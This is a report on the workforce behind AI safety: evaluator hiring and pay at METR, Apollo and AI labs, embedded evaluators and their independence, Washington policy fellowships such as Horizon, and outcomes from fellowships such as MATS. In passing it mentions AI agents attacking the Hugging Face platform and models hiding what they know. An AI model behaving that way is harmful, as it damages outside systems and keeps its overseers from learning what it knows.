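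MATS says that putting safety methods into commercial models takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry, and that nobody can study this work outside the companies. For example, a university researcher could find a way to make a small, freely available model refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, and publish the experiments. To use the method in a commercial model, an engineer has to fit it into a huge codebase and show that the model still writes good code, follows instructions and gets its facts right. If the model gets noticeably worse at any of these, the company may not release the change.

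This is a problem for fellowships, which mostly train people to do research. Employers suggested to MATS that fellows should practise on shared computing clusters and large codebases, proposing changes to other people's software and responding to objections. That would teach them to work like production engineers, but not how any particular company's systems work.

An experienced software engineer can also join a company in an ordinary engineering job and move to safety later. MATS's findings suggest this could work well for production posts. But a transfer depends on a manager having a vacancy, and until then the engineer is helping to build the product, which some people concerned about AI risk would rather not do.

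### Contracts and specialist firms

AI companies also pay outsiders to test their models. A virologist might red-team a model for a few days before its launch while keeping her university post, and a specialist organisation can supply a whole team. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish them, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

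Evaluators also use contractors. In 2025 METR advertised for a remote "model interaction contractor". It also offered a bounty that people could attempt in their own time, and those who did especially well might be considered for a full-time job. Such work is one of the few ways to impress an employer in Berkeley without moving there or knowing anyone.

Contract testers, like staff at the American centre, may be unable to publish their work. Some contracts between AI companies and testing firms bar the firms from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

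### What the adverts offer

The biosecurity salary in the table comes from Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* (2025), and the others are from 2026.

| Post | Employer | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team scientist, biosecurity | Anthropic | $280,000–$340,000 |
| Red-team researcher, cyber | Anthropic | $320,000–$850,000 |
| Member of technical staff | METR | $285,548–$503,116 |
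| Cloud infrastructure engineer | METR | $285,548–$428,581 |
| Application security engineer | METR | $328,000–$579,000 |

The $850,000 maximum may no longer apply. It comes from Anthropic's recruitment page in March 2026, but a copy of the advert on another site in June gives a maximum of $485,000. Anthropic may have lowered the maximum or begun to advertise the senior posts separately, or the other site may be wrong. The minimum is $320,000 in both.

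Salary is also only part of what an AI company pays. Anthropic says in its cyber advert that it matches some donations of equity, so staff evidently receive shares, but it doesn't say how many or what they are worth. METR is a non-profit and has no shares to give. It claims on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs, and the table supports this for most posts. But if a company paid $450,000 in salary and another $300,000 a year in shares (the share figure is invented), someone earning the same salary at METR would get 40% less in total.

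METR matches pension contributions of up to 8% of salary, which is worth about $22,800 a year at the bottom of its salary range. It also says it would pay very experienced researchers much more than the advertised maximum.

### OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness

In late December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to run its programme on severe risks. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* describes the job as testing new models for dangerous capabilities and anticipating how they could go wrong. The new head would "expand, strengthen, and guide" an existing programme in the department that builds OpenAI's safeguards, according to the news article *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’*. Besides weapons and hacking, the risks included models' effects on people's mental health, of which 2025 had given a "preview", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman wants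 to pay some lucky person $555,000 a year*.

Entrepreneur gives the base pay for the OpenAI job as $555,000 plus equity. Tang, in *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*, gives the range as "as much as $555,000", so the headline figure was probably the maximum. It wasn't extraordinary for the field, since METR offers up to $579,000 for a security engineer. OpenAI could also offer shares and authority over a whole programme.

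Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned applicants that the job would be stressful. The post's history may also have put some of them off. OpenAI had moved an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to different work, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes a later departure and several others among the company's safety leaders. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe. John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November.

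Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* suggests that the job is also hard to fill because its holder needs deep technical expertise and has to weigh safety against Altman's fast schedule of product releases. Many good scientists would be bad at telling a chief executive to delay a launch, or wouldn't want to.

OpenAI filled the post early in 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The hire moved a safety specialist from Anthropic to OpenAI without adding anyone to the field. When senior people are this scarce, a company that raises its offer may mostly move a vacancy to a competitor.

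### What outside evaluators look for

In 2026, METR mainly needed engineers. It was hiring mostly for the team that runs its evaluations, and said the work depended much more on software engineering and getting research done than on research science. According to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the evaluator connects a new model to the software that lets it act as an agent, runs it on METR's tasks, reads the transcripts for errors and writes up the results for companies, regulators and the public. Several evaluations may run at once, each with its own deadline and contact at an AI company.

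METR requires strong engineering, speed and attention to detail, and considers research taste desirable but not essential. Its needs differ from those of the research groups that told MATS that taste was the hardest skill to find. METR's infrastructure job requires at least eight years of professional experience with cloud systems and treats familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. Thousands of people in California could probably do the job, so METR is competing with the wider technology industry to hire them.

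METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says money isn't what limits its hiring. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of her August interview with Business Insider, reports that METR has 35 staff and that she would ideally like a team many times larger. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* also says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, so it has grown by about one person every two months since then.

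Changes in METR's pay support her account. In 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By December 2025 its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* job paid $250,000 to $450,000, and METR promised $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. In 2026 the minimum was $285,548, 59% more than in 2024. The jobs aren't identical, so part of the increase may be because METR was looking for more senior people, but an organisation with plenty of suitable applicants has little reason to pay for referrals.

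METR also narrows its pool of candidates by strongly preferring staff who work in Berkeley, usually three to five days a week. Candidates may go through a coding test, a take-home task, several interviews and a paid trial of about two days. Because METR is a non-profit, it can usually sponsor US H-1B work visas without entering the annual lottery, so it can make foreign engineers a more dependable offer than the AI companies can.

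Apollo Research is smaller, with 19 technical staff in the September 2025 count. It has agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. That would be almost a third of those 19, though Apollo has probably grown since.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people leave METR and Apollo for AI companies. METR says several leading companies have built evaluation teams inspired by its work. Those teams want people with the same skills and can offer them shares, so the risk of losing staff is clear. People also move the other way. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 because she thought there should be a neutral organisation to develop evaluations, and because she was one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside it.

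### How many evaluators the new promises require

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

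Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. If all six companies had a team of that size, they would need 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in August.

Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage, because evaluators could not share staff between companies.

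Six people may be too few to assess even one company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team of six would spend most of its time trying to keep up with internal documents, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but a recent investigation supports his argument. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

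OpenAI's programme needs fewer people because it is more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is providing six people for four months, or two person-years if they all work full-time. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment, and METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says the evaluators' access falls well short of an employee's and doesn't meet Altman's promise.

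Legal requirements are harder to drop than promises. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. METR says in its evaluator advert that its evaluations aren't yet fast, reliable or numerous enough to have a fixed role in regulation, and it wants to hire people to change that. The audits may need a manageable number of people. As an example with invented numbers, if the law covered five developers and each audit took six people three months, the audits would require seven or eight full-time staff, compared with 30 for permanent six-person teams inside the same companies.

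Large consultancies could supply people quickly, but the firms with the most spare staff often have the most clients to lose. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic itself is paying for the evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

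Some of the work needs few AI researchers. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety rules has to read records, interview staff and notice when a required approval came after the launch. Auditors in banking and information security already do this, and demand for this kind of work may be the easiest to meet. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company followed its own rules.

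Hiring more testers also can't fix poor tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Some of the new recruits will have to improve the methods, and researchers who can do that are the hardest to find.

### Can evaluators stay independent of the companies?

Like the American centre, evaluators that recruit from AI companies may have staff who own shares in a company they examine or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees may be unable to sell their shares for some time, and that an evaluator might also depend on one company for most of its income.

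Anthropic bars its independent evaluators from owning a stake in the company or depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A strict rule on shares will exclude some recent employees, or require them to give up a large sum of money to take a job that already pays less. METR's embedded team also can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

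Future jobs are harder to control. An evaluator could make its staff promise not to join any company they have assessed for a set period, such as two years. That would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also bar them from some of the best-paid jobs in the field, making recruitment even harder. A less restrictive option is to have someone with no plans to leave review the conclusions, though people don't always disclose such plans.

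Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluators. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and decide which employees the team speaks to. A researcher who wants to join future teams therefore has a reason to avoid seeming difficult, even if she owns no shares in OpenAI and has never worked there.

METR has stronger protection at Anthropic, which can't veto its reports but can remove certain narrow categories of information. METR can then publicly object to the cuts without revealing what they were. Even so, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was published with some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions removed.

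Outside evaluators depend on a company's employees as well as its documents. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, OpenAI's new assessors will find it harder to learn about problems that nobody has written down, however many people they send. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

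## How do people get into think tanks, Congress and policy offices?

Politicians decide whether audits like the ones in Illinois become law, but they depend on their staff to explain what an audit could find and how to word the requirement. Many offices have nobody with a technical background. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes how Travis Moore, then legislative director for a California congressman, had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him very uncomfortable. Moore later founded TechCongress, a non-profit that pays technologists to work in congressional offices. Several other organisations now do the same, and some depend on donors with strong views about AI.

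### What policy staff do

Think-tank researchers work on proposals long before anyone votes on them. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. That September, he testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had added to his fears, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

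Congressional staff decide which of these proposals reach their boss and in what form. Peter Winokur, an engineer, joined Senator Harry Reid's office on a fellowship in 2001 and stayed for almost four years. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, describes his work. He wrote legislation and memos, met lobbyists and public interest groups, and attended meetings on press strategy. He found that people tended to return phone calls from a Senate office. He was in the office from 8:00 to 6:30 and spent many of those hours on an energy bill that never became law.

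Agency staff turn laws into rules and programmes. A data scientist on a fellowship at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, studied whether those controls could reduce dangers involving both AI and biology. Another fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, so a technologist who joins an agency may work on something other than AI.

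### Why employers want people who have done it before

A bill on computer chips shows why policy employers value political timing and the ability to work with opponents. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office had already co-written letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's business with China. Senators then added the bill to their version of the annual defence bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

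Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a proposal has a better chance of becoming law as part of that bill than on its own, although the House and Senate still have to agree on the final text. A newcomer might know far more about chips than anyone in Banks's office and still miss the deadline for amendments, write to the wrong committee or not realise that Warren's staff would help. A new adviser can't learn from a textbook which senator is likely to object this month or what would change his mind.

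Remco Zwetsloot was recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he says that many candidates knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made hiring them risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this was a loss to government, but there were few programmes he could send the technical candidates to, and in 2022 he co-founded one.

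### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies and pays them to work in Washington. It began as a project of the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which supported its first class of 15 fellows in 2022. By 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort and describes each step of the application. Applicants had to answer written questions by 30 August 2026. Those who advance go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants don't need policy experience, but they usually need to show knowledge of their subject through work, research,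 courses or serious self-study.

From January to March 2027 the fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

Matching happens in April and May. Each fellow chooses which offices or think tanks to approach, and Horizon arranges introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. The hosts make the offers. Horizon says nearly all fellows find a host and most get more than one offer. That is a good result, though Horizon has already selected the candidates carefully and the host gets a full-time worker without paying a salary.

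Most placements start in the summer. The host directs and supervises the work, while Horizon pays for it.

| Level | Usual background | Placement | Salary, 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work and no PhD | 6 months, think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | At least 3 years of relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years of work, including leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

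Every fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Some fellows can renew for a second term, so the Horizon Institute for Public Service advertises one to two years of funding in a job listing.

Pay for ordinary fellows rose from $105,000 in 2023 to $113,000 for the 2026 cohort, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and then by 15% for 2027. Junior fellows' pay rose only 4% for 2027. In 2023 Zwetsloot said he wanted to pay enough that salary wouldn't be a reason to turn the fellowship down, but not so much that it would attract people who wouldn't accept a government salary afterwards. The new senior level makes that balance harder to keep, because a senior fellow on $190,000 who moved to a technical job at the US government's AI testing centre would get a rise of at most $7,200.

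The process is slow for a fast-changing field. Someone who applied in August 2026 will start work about a year later. In 2026 Horizon also set up a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people who already have relevant experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Horizon wants fellows who can contribute from their first day, according to Opportunity Desk.

### What Horizon's alumni figure can't show

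Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government after the fellowship. Founders Pledge's earlier, undated evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100%. A small drop is unsurprising as the number of alumni grows, and over 90% is still very high.

But the figure is a poor measure of counterfactual impact, because Horizon deliberately selects people who want to work in public service. Suppose 92 out of 100 alumni have policy jobs. If 70 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship changed 22 careers, but if only 20 would have, it changed 72. The figure also covers any full-time policy job, so it doesn't show how many alumni work on AI or how long they stay.

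A fairer test would compare the last few people Horizon accepted with the first few it rejected, and count how many in each group were working in policy three years later. Founders Pledge instead interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. People tend to speak well of a programme that paid them and found them a job, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors. Even so, it said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

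A fellow who would otherwise have stayed in industry might still take a permanent job that someone just as good would have filled. The case for impact is stronger during the placement itself. If a Senate office has no money for another adviser, a fellow paid by an outside funder gives it an extra person.

### Other ways in

TechCongress began placing technologists in Congress in 2016 and had placed nearly 100 by late 2023. It prefers applicants with a general interest in technology policy, and Moore considers it a warning sign if they only want to work on AI. The program is therefore a poor choice for someone focused on a single issue, but a fellow who can also handle privacy or telecoms is probably more useful to a small office.

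TechCongress's results also show that Congress lacks the money to employ willing candidates whom its own offices have already tried out. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third can, so about half of those who want to stay have to leave. He describes a "resource crunch" in staff budgets. TechCongress's figure isn't comparable with Horizon's 90%, which counts jobs anywhere in policy.

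The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much larger and older programme. In 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies, nearly three times as many as TechCongress had placed in its whole history. AAAS covers every branch of science, though that year it added a group of six AI fellows in the Senate.

People who can't move to Washington yet can apply for Horizon's Career Accelerator, a nine-month, part-time online programme that offers a mentor, introductions to hiring managers and help with applications, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*. It pays no salary, but participants can request up to $100,000 for relocation, courses, or an unpaid or badly paid policy job. Few are likely to get close to the maximum. In early 2026 Horizon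 aimed to distribute a little over $1 million a year among 100 to 150 participants, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. That is an average of roughly $7,000 to $10,000 each.

The usual route is to start as an intern or junior staffer and learn about AI later. It suits people who are better at politics than at programming, and Zwetsloot's experience at CSET suggests that employers value people who have taken it. But junior staffers have little control over the subjects they work on. They could spend two years on farm subsidies, though they would learn how a committee works. Some of these jobs also evidently pay so little that Horizon offers grants to people who take them.

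All of these routes lead to American institutions, so a European who wants to influence the EU's rules has to look for openings in Brussels. Horizon fellows need the right to work in the United States, and the Accelerator can't sponsor visas.

### What policy jobs pay

Policy jobs pay far less than technical jobs at AI companies and evaluators. A Horizon fellow earns $130,000, less than half of METR's lowest technical salary. Horizon advertised a programme director job at $110,000 to $150,000 or more, including healthcare and retirement contributions, which gives some idea of what a manager at a Washington policy non-profit earns.

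Congress is harder to summarise because people who do similar work can be paid by different organisations. In 2015 and 2016, three fellows worked on the same energy bill for senators on one committee. One received $60,000 from a scientific society, while the other two received $90,868 and $124,000 from two national laboratories. POGO's review of Senate records found that most fellows earned far less than permanent staff. Winokur was an exception, earning $120,000 in the early 2000s, close to the most Senate staff could earn at the time.

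These figures are old, and none is a typical salary for a permanent congressional adviser, but they show that a fellow's pay depends more on the sponsor than on the job. Someone comparing two fellowships should ask what the host would pay afterwards, because the fellowship salary may not predict it.

### Do donors gain influence over the law?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to require licences for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first fellows. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

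Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also argued that licensing would protect the leading companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Tim Stretton of POGO called the fellows' placements a conflict of interest and said fellows shouldn't draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain.

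Zwetsloot replied that Horizon's fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He has said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not their smaller rivals. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

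The denial of screening is mostly credible, but Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship which said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's website by the time of Politico's report. Some fellows have since published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, which would be odd if Horizon were selecting people who agreed with those arguments.

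But a donor can influence Congress without choosing anyone's opinions. If a foundation pays for twenty experts on AI and biosecurity and nobody pays for twenty experts on housing, Congress will hear more about AI and biosecurity, even if every fellow is neutral. Horizon's replies don't really answer this objection. The best answer is that host offices want the help, and they decide whether to take a fellow and what the fellow works on. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington has so few staff with technical expertise.

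Later reporting makes the charge of commercial gain look weaker. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. It also linked some of them to work on export controls for chips. These controls limit what American chipmakers can sell to China, so they hardly benefit the technology industry as a whole. But many effective altruists support them, so the fellows may still have advanced a cause that matters to Horizon's donors. Banks's office, which had hosted a fellow, didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the GAIN AI Act.

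Companies have paid for fellows more directly. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for AAAS's six AI fellows in 2023. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI, had suggested the programme and asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. Stretton compared the funding to banks paying for staff on the committee that regulates banking.

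The sponsors aren't fully independent of one another either. TechCongress has stopped taking corporate money, but Impala's profile of Horizon's grants, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. A congressional office that tries to balance a Horizon fellow with one from another programme may therefore be relying partly on the same funds.

Moore argues that people who understand technology are better at resisting lobbyists. His own call to a technology company supports this, since an office without an expert has to get its facts from outside. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the more practical criticism that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds lasting expertise. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships aren't a long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent experts.

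### The ethics rules, and how well they work

Both chambers let outside organisations pay fellows if the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education. The Senate rules in the table come from the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. The House rules come from POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, which covers records up to July 2018.

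| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | No work on issues related to the funder's interests | No work that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor |
| Code of conduct | Written agreement for full-time service of more than 90 days | Fellows must follow the code, but the House collects no agreement |
| Public report of who pays and how much | At the start, every quarter and at the end, for service of more than four weeks | None |

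The Senate also requires a personal financial disclosure from anyone who works there for more than 60 days at or above a set rate of pay, which was $150,160 in 2025. A Horizon senior fellow would be well above that threshold. An ordinary fellow's salary and two regular stipends total $150,000, just below it.

The Senate committee's rule on conflicts is unclear about which fellows it covers. In one place, the committee applies it to fellows whose money comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry, and in another to any programme with an outside funder. The 35% from AI companies probably didn't make AAAS's programme "primarily" industry-funded, so its fellows could work on AI under the narrower wording. It is also unclear whether a donor's concern about a danger counts as an "interest" in the same way as a company's profits. If it does, a strict reading would stop many AI fellows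 from doing the AI work that offices want them for.

The problem in the House is different because its Ethics Committee describes a fellow as someone on a mid-career education programme. According to the committee's manual, as quoted by POGO, the fellow's employer continues to pay them. This description fits a laboratory scientist on loan to a committee better than a recent PhD whom Horizon pays only for the placement.

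A Senate supervisor reports who pays a fellow, but nobody has to report who funds the fellowship organisation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave 39% of it. Another 58% came through three organisations that manage donor-advised funds and don't have to name the clients whose money they pass on. The filings therefore can't show whether Horizon depended mainly on one donor. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the public should know where such fellows come from.

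Offices haven't reliably followed even the existing rules. Of 442 reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14% didn't name the source of the fellow's income. Many fellows had no paperwork at all. POGO compared AAAS's list of 230 Senate placements since 2008 with the forms on file, and found both required forms for only 30% of them. The share was 50% in 2017–18. Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit a Senate office in person.

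POGO wants the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rule and both chambers to put the forms online. It also sponsors congressional fellows itself, and publishes each fellow's stipend and supervising office. During the placement, its staff may discuss only employment matters with the fellows. Other sponsors could do the same without waiting for Congress, and could also publish the names of their largest donors.

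## How are people encouraged to move into the field, and does it work?

Horizon and TechCongress choose among people who already want to work on technology policy. Other organisations offer reading, advice, courses and research training to students and professionals who may never have considered a career in AI safety. Some also help employers find candidates.

### Guides, groups and courses

80,000 Hours reaches people through books, podcasts and videos. One video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", has more than three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025. The new edition of its career guide, planned for May 2026, has two extra chapters on how AI affects the job market and why 80,000 Hours considers AI the most pressing issue facing society.

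80,000 Hours also offers free calls with an adviser. Its four advisers planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate they would speak to about 1,200 people a year, so most readers have to rely on general advice that can't account for their savings, family or chances of getting a job.

Students can join a university AI safety group. Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024, supports the people who run these groups. In about a year it expanded its network from a few dozen groups to nearly 100 and gave out more than $1.4 million in grants, roughly $14,000 per group. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* praises the groups because they reach many students and need only a very small organisation to support them. Organisers learn to recruit people and run events, which would make them good field-builders, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better.

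The next step is often a short course. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several of the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. The leaders also advised applicants to publish their work and go to events, so they didn't expect a course certificate to be enough.

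Many people then look for vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements that it attributes to the board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who applied through the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. But the board was also sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024, and some of the people hired would probably have seen the advert on the employer's own website anyway.

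### How a research fellowship works

Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. It also says many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, citing research that its author, Zurek, had not yet published.

MATS is somewhat less selective. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 (5.5%) got offers. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), an AI model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and AI models scored the rest. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

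MATS says its summer programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online. Each fellow had a research manager and a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, AISI or METR. A fellow might spend the first two weeks planning a way to detect when a model is hiding what it knows, then run the experiments while the mentor checks the results, and finally write a draft paper. MATS paid a $15,000 stipend, provided $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel.

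About three-quarters of fellows continue in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The extension gives them time to finish a paper and gives employers longer to see who can work independently.

MATS now runs three programmes a year instead of two. According to MATS, its autumn 2026 stipend was $5,000 a month, only $200 more than in summer 2023. Some competitors pay more, such as Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, which offers $8,400 a month on its Astra Fellowship. AI companies also run fellowships. OpenAI's began in September 2026, and the company expects fellows to produce substantial research, such as a paper or dataset, by February.

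Picking the right people is hard. In MATS's selection data, information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them. These figures may be too low, since mentors rate only the people MATS admits. Even so, MATS has probably rejected many people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

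### What fellows do next

Kidd says that 80% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations or teams in the field. Clay got a similar result in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using 647 online profiles of past participants in nine fellowships, including MATS. MATS has published more detailed results from a 2024 alumni survey and from its spring 2024 extension.

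| Source | People covered | Share working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | A cohort of 36 fellows | 61% full-time, 22% doing some related work |
| Kidd | MATS alumni from before 2025 | 80% |
| Clay | 647 profiles from nine fellowships | About 80% |

These figures agree closely, but "working on AI safety" doesn't always mean having a job. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents worked or interned in the field, and another 29% did research on their own. Of the spring 2024 extension fellows, 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. By December 2024, 17% had not found employment.

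The samples are also weak. Only 46% of alumni answered the 2024 survey. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share still in it would be 36%, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90%. Clay produced his 80% estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety work, and warns readers to treat it as a rough indication. His data cover only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and include some who were still fellows at the time.

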